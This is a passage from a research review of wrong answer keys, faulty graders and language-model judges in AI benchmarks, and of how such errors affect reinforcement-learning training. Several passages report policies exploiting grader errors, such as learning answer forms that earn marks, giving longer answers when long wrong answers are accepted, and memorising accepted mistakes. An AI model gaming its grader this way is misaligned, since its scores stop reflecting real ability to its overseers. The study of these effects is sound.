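- a benchmark error, where the key is wrong, or the question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information.

The next table gives their counts, along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after the audit. The scores are averages over repeated attempts.

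| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100, 82 |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
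| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |

The first three tests draw on exercises like those in textbooks and competitions. The reviewers blamed the model in 4 of the 152 cases from these tests and the test or its grader in the other 148.

The benchmark errors varied widely. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gives −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The question's writer had derived the correct expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. A mistake like this behaves like a random error. A question in PRISM-Physics has no correct answer, because it asks how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving any distance, speed or times. Its accepted answer is 33 nanoseconds.

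Most of the faults in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics were unrelated to the answer keys. Both tests use rule-based graders, which often failed to recognise the accepted answer in another form. In one PHYBench problem, the key gives the tension in a rope as √6*P*/18, and the grader gave no marks for the equivalent answer *P*/(3√6). The error is systematic, so a policy trained against the grader could learn to write the algebraic form that earns the mark.

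Correct answers can also be marked wrong because their wording differs from the key's. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, puts each question to a model twice, once with the relevant policy clause and once without. In an early version, 168 of 3,042 combinations of model and question were marked wrong both times. Many of these apparent reasoning failures were correct answers in a different form, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". The failures fell to 77 after nine free-text questions were turned into multiple choice, though the developers note that seeing the options may also have made the questions easier.

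CritPt is the hardest case to interpret because its official answers are secret. The auditors worked out their own answers, and could not tell whether the official key or the official grader had caused the low scores. On the 56 of 70 questions they reviewed, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent under their marking before they changed any wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 per cent on the full test, about twice its official score of 32.3 per cent. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from the evaluation, not from flawed questions.

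Experts also make errors when they re-mark answers. On the first four tests in the table, two reviewers independently judged 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed about 56 (29 per cent). A third reviewer resolved these disagreements. In 34 of the 56 cases, the first two disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, which doesn't affect the verdict on the model. The reviewers could also see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced their decisions.

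### When the model corrects the expert

These physics tests had been public for some time, and some of their questions came from older published material. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *TheoPhysEval* by asking specialists for 50 research calculations whose answers, as far as they knew, had not appeared anywhere. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. They kept the calculations that models could solve, so filtering did not raise the share of wrong answer keys.

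Chandra and colleagues' best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right. It seemed to do worse at first, but when they took the apparent mistakes back to the specialists, several turned out to come from subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model's answers. No system solved the one remaining problem, whose intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

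Some of these specialists' answers were wrong, even though they knew their subjects well and many had adapted the problems from their own recent papers. When a model disagreed with them in this set, it was more often right than wrong, as the calculation predicts for a very accurate model. The specialists rechecked their work where the model disagreed and found the mistakes themselves, so the model's answer alone didn't settle which was correct.

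Agreement among many models can also help auditors choose which keys to check. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. An AI auditor then reviewed the keys to those 107 questions, and 65 were still flagged after a second review of the ones it had flagged. The auditor flagged none of a sample of 60 questions that every model had answered correctly.

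Of the 65 flagged questions, 18 had a wrong key, one had an outdated key, 22 had a defensible alternative answer, and 24 were ambiguous. Among a further 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, the auditor found only two outdated keys. Outdated keys therefore seem to be a minor problem in these medical tests, unlike in the time-sensitive questions that Jiang and colleagues selected. However, an auditor whose own medical knowledge is out of date would miss some cases. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions for clinicians to check.

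### The bad keys that a model matches

An audit that checks only a model's apparent mistakes can find only false rejections. If the key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct and the audit never checks it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed a multiple-choice key only if at most one model had agreed with it. The review found and corrected two errors, both in a high-school exam. It would have missed any error that two or more models shared with the key.

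On four of their six tests, Ansari and colleagues also reviewed only the questions the model had failed. Their audit runs covered 502 questions, of which the model failed 250. Reviewers attributed 238 of those failures to the benchmark or the grader. Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, so the audit doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives some idea of how much an audit can miss if it covers only the questions a model fails, because experts examined all 50 of its questions. They found faults in 30. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol gave at least one accepted answer in four attempts on 36 questions. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 16 of those 36 were faulty, and an audit of only the questions it failed every time would have found at most 14 of the 30 faulty ones. Many of the faults were missing assumptions, so a model could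 legitimately give the accepted answer by guessing what the question's author had in mind.

One-sided review also affects the corrected scores. On the first four tests, Ansari and colleagues looked for faulty questions only among the model's failures, and removed them instead of repairing them. In the audit run on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model gave the accepted answer on 104 of 202 questions, or 51 per cent. Removing the 86 benchmark errors raises its score to 104 of 116, or 90 per cent, although no verdict changed. The removals were justified, and in many cases the model had solved the question correctly despite the bad key. But any questions on which it matched a bad key remain in the test and count in its favour. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, from 61 to 87 per cent, is better evidence, because the experts reviewed all 50 questions and dropped only one.

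The medical audit also checked a sample of 60 questions on which all twelve models agreed with the key, and found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The models unanimously agreed with the key on 1,448 questions, so as many as 70 or so of those keys could be wrong, slightly more than the 65 flagged among the questions every model failed. An AI auditor is also least likely to notice a mistake that twelve other AI models have all made.

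The calculation of whether the key or the model is at fault also assumed that the model never matches a bad key. Real models sometimes do. On the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that later needed repair, the models tested by Zhai and colleagues had originally scored between 8 and 20 per cent, although some of those marks may have come from questions with faulty wording and a correct answer. If a model matches bad keys a share *g* of the time, the formula becomes

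*f*(1 − *g*) / (*f*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)).

For the model with 99 per cent accuracy on sound questions, a *g* of 20 per cent lowers the chance that the key is at fault only slightly, from 84 to 81 per cent. But if developers have trained the model on this key, or on others with the same mistakes, and it now reproduces 90 per cent of those mistakes, the chance falls to 34 per cent. An auditor would then have no disagreement to investigate for 45 of the 50 bad keys.

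## Judges given a wrong or outdated reference answer

A string check applies a bad answer key exactly as written, but a language model judge has also learned facts that may conflict with the key. If the key lists China as the most populous country and the judge has learned that India is, the judge might grade by the key, by what it learned, or by some mixture of the two.

### Swapping the reference answer

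In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into existing answer keys. They took 1,000 questions each from SciQ (science), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and a version of Natural Questions, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. A "random swap" replaced the reference answer with another of the same type from the same set. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell, an actor. A "plausible swap" used a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. Lee and colleagues kept only swapped answers that all thirteen of their judges considered wrong.

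They then prepared two responses to each question, one giving the original answer and one the swapped answer, and had each judge mark both responses against both references. A judge that follows its instructions accepts a response if it matches the reference in view, and otherwise rejects it. The main measure was

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

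On SciQ with random swaps, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while the newer GPT-5 fell from 97.6 to 95.3. The open-weight Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6 to 49.3, while the version trained to reason before answering fell from 99.0 to 85.2. Larger judges were not reliably better at following the key.

Judges with accuracy near 50 per cent can behave very differently from one another. The next table shows how often some of the judges accepted each response on SciQ when the reference answer had been randomly swapped.

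| Judge | Accepts the wrong answer in the key | Accepts the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86 per cent of responses that gave the true answer and about the same share of those that gave the key's answer, as if a response had to match both the key and what the model had learned in training. The small reasoning model accepted most responses of both kinds, as if matching either was enough. Of these six judges, only Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer much more often than the one in the key.

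Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' own knowledge. To test this, they took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could carry out the comparison when the swapped key matched their own answer. But they marked about as well with the original key, which contradicted their answer in this control. A judge is probably less confident on questions where it disagrees with the key, so the control suggests that a conflict matters mainly when the judge is confident.

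Two other results fit this explanation. The gap was larger when the swapped answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, perhaps because the judges had learned more about the famous person. On FreshQA, the gap was smallest for questions about fast-changing facts, where what a model has learned is less reliable.

Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its gap on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the judge followed the reference without step-by-step reasoning but not with it. In all 50, the judge explicitly relied on its own knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* example, it wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it rejected "Bing Russell". With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the gap.

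An outdated answer is usually much more believable than Bing Russell, so the plausible swaps on FreshQA are the closest match to a key that has gone out of date. On these swaps, eleven of the thirteen judges rejected the true answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and twelve accepted the key's wrong answer at least 90 per cent of the time. The judges therefore overruled absurd keys fairly often, but rarely overruled keys that were wrong in the believable way an outdated one would be.

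### Judges that don't know the answer

A judge can't usefully overrule the reference answer to a question it would get wrong itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the judge's own ability to answer matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. GPT-4 had generated the MT-Bench reference answers, and the researchers had to rewrite them because 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses.

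Five of these models also acted as judges, and Krumdick and colleagues compared their verdicts with the experts'. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The next table shows GPT-4o's results for picking the correct response from a pair.

| Reference in view | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
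|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o judged responses well only on questions it could answer itself. It seemed to judge even less well when shown its own wrong answer, although the margins of error overlap slightly. A correct reference answer largely made up for its missing knowledge.

References helped mainly because they were correct, not because people had written them. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question. When people edited the correct references to reach a wrong answer in the same style, agreement fell to 0.21. A subtly wrong reference was worse than an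 irrelevant one, probably because the judges could recognize that the irrelevant one was useless.

Some judges still accepted correct responses that contradicted these edited references. In a few cases, the judge identified the error in the reference and overruled it. More often, the judge made an error of its own, such as marking the response and the reference as being in agreement. Accepting a correct response despite a wrong reference is therefore not good evidence that a judge can identify the correct answer.

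### Documents that are no longer in force

An answer can also become wrong when a new standard or regulation replaces the one it cites, even if it quotes the old one accurately. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges detect this. They used 48 replacements among the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose publisher keeps an index of which document replaced which.

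Each test question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited a document that a newer one had already replaced. Judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, without any sentences in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. In most conditions the judges also saw the cited document's entry in a record of replacements. With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple lookup would.

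Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. They counted a catch only if the judge flagged the cited document as replaced by a newer one.

| Judge | Caught with no record | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
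| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference. When Shah and colleagues gave the judges a way to report that the record conflicted with the documents, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, so it had often detected the conflict. The other three judges rarely or never used it.

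When warned that the record might omit replacements, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had missed with the incomplete record, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 answers citing documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of these when given the incomplete record alone, and to eight when also given the warning, the same number as with no record. It had apparently gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

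Shah and colleagues' judges followed a misleading record, whereas many of the judges Lee and colleagues tested did not follow a wrong answer key. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues' judges could already answer the SciQ questions, while Shah and colleagues' judges had to infer a replacement from how similar two abstracts were. Shah and colleagues could not establish the cause, and their judges were also mostly newer models.

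Deferring to a reference can be harmful in law, where a later act may repeal an earlier one or extend its validity. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked European Union acts. They had models answer the questions rather than grade answers. The models worked first from memory, then with the real documents, and then with versions containing subtle changes to details such as dates and scope. The prompt allowed them to disregard misleading text.

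| Model | From memory | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so the altered documents led the two larger models to wrong answers, including on questions they could have answered from memory. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. The evidence for a steady trend is weak, because Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B, and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS did about equally badly.

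They also argue that law is more vulnerable than medicine. With altered medical texts, GPT-OSS 120B still answered 54.8 per cent of questions correctly, but Gemini scored 18.8 per cent and Llama 11.9, so the contrast between law and medicine depends heavily on the GPT-OSS models. The alterations were also designed to mislead, unlike a statute that has simply gone out of date.

### When a judge should follow the key

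Lee and colleagues regard any departure from the key as a failure, because the judge's task is to compare a response with the reference. If every judge follows the key, scores don't depend on which judge the developers chose, and developers can fix wrong verdicts by correcting the key. Some test sets also deliberately use counterfactual answers, and a judge that used the real answers instead would grade responses wrongly.

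But if the aim is to reward correct answers, a judge's accuracy should be measured against the truth, not the key. Each question has two responses, one giving the true answer and the other a wrong one, so with a swapped key a judge's accuracy against the truth is 100 per cent minus its accuracy against the key. For random swaps on SciQ, accuracy against the truth is 4.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 50.2 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o usually rejected the wrong answer, but it usually rejected the true answer as well. Given an outdated key, a judge like this would usually reject both the outdated answer, "China", and the correct one, "India".

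Which policy gives more correct verdicts depends on the questions where the key and the judge disagree. Following the key is better only if the key is right more often than the judge on those questions. Suppose that the key is right on a share *K* of all questions and the judge on a share *J*, and that their errors are independent. The key alone is right on *K*(1 − *J*) of the questions, and the judge alone on *J*(1 − *K*). The difference is

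*K*(1 − *J*) − *J*(1 − *K*) = *K* − *J*,

so the judge should follow the key if the key is more accurate overall.

Whether a judge should follow the key depends on which is more accurate, and that can vary with the kind of question. If the key is 95 per cent accurate and the judge 90 per cent, the judge should generally follow the key. But if the key is only 70 per cent accurate on time-sensitive questions and the judge 80 per cent, then out of every 100 such questions the judge alone is right on 24 and the key alone on 14, so the judge should overrule the key on those questions. However, if the judge learned from text as old as the key, it will often share the outdated answer, and the two won't disagree.

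Even a fairly poor reference answer can help when the judge has little knowledge of the subject. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict on 95.8 per cent with a reference answer and 78.9 per cent without one. For most of the other judges, accuracy fell by between 5 and 19 points without the reference answer.

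These figures suggest roughly how many wrong answers a key can contain before the judge would do better without it. Suppose Qwen3-32B followed wrong references as faithfully as correct ones. If the incorrect responses all repeated the key's mistakes, the key would help until about 18 per cent of its answers were wrong. If they contained unrelated mistakes, the judge would still be right to reject them, and this limit would rise to about 37 per cent. Some of the drift scores Jiang and colleagues found for time-sensitive questions are around or above the higher limit, though a judge without the key, relying on memory, might also do worse on those questions.

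Lee and colleagues suggest training judges to follow the reference answer more closely, using examples in which the right verdict requires overriding their prior knowledge. This would help if the answer key is kept up to date. If the key is outdated, a judge that follows it more closely will mark current answers wrong more consistently. GPT-5 already marked them wrong on nearly all of FreshQA's plausible swaps.

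## Models trained against wrong keys and unreliable judges

When a key or a judge wrongly rejects an answer in a test, the mistake only lowers the model's score, but in training it also changes the model. Since 2025, several groups have trained models against graders with known mistakes to measure how much harm the mistakes do and whether the harm extends to questions the grader never marked.

### The dispute over wrong answer keys

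The first results suggested that even a key full of wrong answers does little harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They built a key of only wrong answers by having the model attempt each training problem many times, taking its most common answer, and keeping only the problems where that answer differed from the reference. The model was then rewarded only for giving that wrong answer. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

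| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (half of responses, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with wrong answer keys produced more than four-fifths of the gain that training with correct ones did. But two other model families, Llama and OLMo, usually gained little from wrong keys or got worse.

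Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. It couldn't run the code, but the roughly 65 per cent of solutions that included it were right far more often than the others. Training on wrong answers or random rewards made the model write code more often. Forcing it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent. They suggested two more reasons why wrong answers might help. Many of these answers were close to the correct one, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. The policy could also earn a reward only if the checker could find its final answer, so it learned the format. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, they warn that large gains on Qwen models can appear without an improvement in ability.

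*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested these rewards and attributed the gains to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 40 per cent of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and then solved it. Shao and colleagues' results on a 2025 mathematics competition, held after the models' training data ended, also fit this explanation. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

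Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the "wrong" answers were right, including eight in a sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer in another form. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a program and a second model to find supposedly wrong answers that matched the list. They discarded 16.4 per cent of the data, which left 12,769 problems.

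A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for format. The average loss rose from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, on data with half the answers wrong. Models trained with these algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than one trained in the ordinary way on clean data.

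The mislabelled sixth of the data probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. On MATH-500, wrong answers lowered scores by 5.0 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's. If the loss grows steadily between the two shares of wrong answers that Zhu and Kang report, making another 16 per cent of the answers wrong should lower scores by only about 1.5 points. Differences in how the two groups trained and tested their models may explain the rest.

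The two sets of results are still compatible, because even a wrong key can teach a policy to state its answer properly and to use methods it already knows. Zhu and Kang's model trained against a wrong key did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. The training had made it more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

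The wrong answers in this dispute were the model's own most frequent mistakes, so they were easy to learn. The policy's average reward was 149 per cent higher on the wrong key than on the clean one, and its responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Random errors can do much less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when no rewards were reversed. A Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, so the harm also depends on the model.

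### Mistakes that people made

Zhu and Kang then studied mistakes that people had made in ordinary work. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn a question in plain English into a database query. The checker runs the model's query and the stored one, and gives a reward if the results match. Zhu and Kang drew 600 items at random from BIRD's training data. One author proposed corrections and another verified them, and in the end they corrected 372 items, or 62 per cent.

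Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. Models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals. The test set also contained errors, and Zhu and Kang used a version with 161 of its 498 items corrected. With the uncorrected test set, models trained on faulty queries might have gained marks for repeating similar faults. An algorithm meant to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably help, and on one model it did significantly worse than ordinary training.

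This is stronger evidence about real keys than the mathematics experiments, because the mistakes were genuine and both versions covered the same questions. But 62 per cent is a very high error rate, and the experiment doesn't separate careless slips from misunderstandings that several annotators shared.

### Wrong answers that the policy can produce

A wrong label (a wrong reference answer used in training) does not always teach the policy anything. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a label active if the policy sometimes produces it and inactive if the policy never does. If none of the policy's responses to a question matches the label, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If one matches, training makes that wrong answer more likely.

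Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, another small model, on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced correct answers with either inactive labels, which were strings the model was unlikely to write, or active labels, which were wrong answers it had just given. The next table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. The untrained model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics tests and 27.7 on the others.

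| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

In mathematics, the two kinds of label harmed performance about equally in the middle of the range. Outside mathematics, active labels were worse at every level, and at 90 per cent the model scored lower than it had at the start on both sets of tests.

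When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the key, accuracy fell well below the untrained model's. This is an apparent exception, since a random number seems like an inactive label. It may have happened because the policy occasionally reached such a number by mistake, and only those mistakes earned a reward.

An outdated answer is probably an active label, though this is an inference, because Yang and colleagues studied only mathematics. The answer was once correct, and text written at the time repeats it, so a model that learned from that text will sometimes give it. But if a key contains an arithmetic slip, the model is not especially likely to make the same one. Ten outdated answers may therefore do more harm than ten slips.

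### Why mislabelled problems improve at first

Yang and colleagues found that when half the labels were wrong, the policy at first got better at the mislabelled problems too. They measured accuracy by comparing the policy's most frequent answer to each problem with the correct one. Accuracy rose at a similar rate on mislabelled and correctly labelled problems, to more than 60 per cent. Accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind only later.

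Their explanation is that all the problems share one set of parameters, so learning to solve one can help with another. For a mislabelled problem, they follow the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving the correct answer and its probability of giving the wrong label. On average, this changes at each step in proportion to

γ(1 − ρ)*G*_c − ρ*G*_n.

Here ρ is the share of wrong labels, *G*_c and *G*_n are the average strengths of the training signal from correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning the correct answer to one problem helps with another. The correct answer gains ground as long as

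ρ < γ*G*_c / (γ*G*_c + *G*_n).

If the two signals are equally strong, the limit is γ/(1 + γ), which is 50 per cent when γ is 1 and 9 per cent when γ is 0.1. The proof also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label.

The formula suggests why the improvement stops. Once the policy solves a correctly labelled problem every time, all its responses score the same and the problem stops contributing. *G*_c then falls, which lowers the limit, while the mislabelled problems keep pulling the policy in the wrong direction.

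Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this sharing directly. Developers usually combine the training signals from dozens or hundreds of questions into one update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own signal accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of a set of 76 problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and served as the label.

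This qualifies Rad and colleagues' theory, which treats each prompt separately. In a large batch, an isolated wrong label has little influence even on its own question, at least until the policy has trained on that question several times.

Errors with something in common are different, because their effects add up. Wilson and colleagues prove that random flips only shrink the expected update, in line with the earlier theory of random errors. If the errors share a direction, part of the update points the wrong way however large the batch is. Relative to the correct update, the size of this part approaches

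ε(*s*_e/*s*_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

In this formula, ε is the share of questions with errors, *s*_e and *s*_g are the typical sizes of the erroneous and correct signals, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely signals of each kind agree across questions. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the contrast by experiment. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30 per cent of the rewards at random, but lost it when they flipped the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones.

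This sharing probably helps less with outdated facts than with mathematical problems. Practice in algebra helps with many problems, but learning the capital of France doesn't help a model work out that India has overtaken China, so γ is probably close to zero for these facts. A model trained mainly on older text may also start out more likely to give the old answer, in which case the proof doesn't apply. Both points are inferences, since neither group trained on facts that had changed.

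### Replacing labels during training

Yang and colleagues used the early improvement to build a method called Online Label Refinement. The policy first trains on the original labels for a few passes through the data, five in the best setting. The method then replaces a problem's label with the policy's most common answer if the share of responses giving that answer has been rising and the answer has also been the most common one over all of training so far.

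With half the labels wrong, the method raised the mathematics average from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong labels were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. More than 90 per cent of the replacement answers were correct, and dropping either condition made the choice of labels about 20 points less accurate. A method that ignored the labels and trained only on the policy's most common answers scored 36.9, so even a half-wrong key contained useful information. With 90 per cent active wrong labels, refinement raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the untrained model's score.

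The method depends on the policy finding the correct answer on its own, which is plausible for a math problem but less so for a fact that has changed. If the policy mostly gives the same outdated answer as the key, the method leaves the key's answer in place. If the key is up to date but the policy increasingly gives the old answer, the method could even replace the current answer with the outdated one.

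### Judges whose mistakes change during training

A judge may make more mistakes as the policy learns, whereas the mistakes in an answer key stay the same throughout training. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026), for example, Mao, Wen and colleagues trained an agent to buy products that matched a description, using a language model that imitated the online shop and predicted whether each purchase met the requirements. They then checked these predictions by replaying the agent's actions in the real shop software. Between the 30th and 75th training updates, false acceptances rose from 37 to 131 in every 1,024 attempts, while false rejections stayed between 8 and 12.

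The errors affected training in 422 of the 434 groups of attempts that contained one. They had no effect in the other 12 because all the errors in a group were in the same direction and every attempt still had the same score. In one comparison, correcting only the false acceptances in half of the groups raised the agent's success rate from 45.0 to 60.5 per cent, and correcting only the false rejections raised it to 52.5. Correcting both gave 55.0, less than correcting the false acceptances alone, so differences of a few points may be chance. In a second environment, false rejections were more common than false acceptances.

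False rejections matter especially when a policy can decline to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 814 runs to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

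The graders included ordinary answer keys, a much stronger model (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and five judges that saw no reference answer and were about the same size as the policies. These judges gave the probability that an answer was correct. With a pass mark of 0.5, the judge that Yue and Vance used most accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tried stricter pass marks. At one of these, a judge accepted as many answers as the key did, and at the strictest it accepted only 35 per cent.

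### Verdicts on single answers rarely spread

Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers, with no pattern a model could detect, to test what the policies learned from individual mistakes. After training, the grader accepted about 84 per cent of a policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 or 36 per cent of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorised the accepted mistakes one by one, mainly when training repeated the same questions. Longer training without repeats added little.

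Experiments with real judges gave a similar result. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Correct verdicts hardly spread to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a simple rule for the untrained models: sample 32 answers to each question and say "I don't know" where the answers disagreed most. On a 100-point scale, policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The best-informed graders' knowledge led to about one more corrected answer per hundred new questions. This supports the guess that γ is close to zero for separate facts, although the training method also deliberately kept the policies close to the original models.

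Grader errors affected answers to new questions whenever they followed a pattern the policy could recognise in a question or reproduce in an answer. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The effect was about two-thirds as large as on the training questions.

### Twelve answers about former states

Some judges were less confident about countries that no longer exist. Yue and Vance took only the questions about the best-known subjects from PopQA, and the 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly. At the strictest pass mark, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers, although it rated at least some of them as probably right. It gave "Rome" a 96 per cent chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but the pass mark required more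 than 98 per cent.

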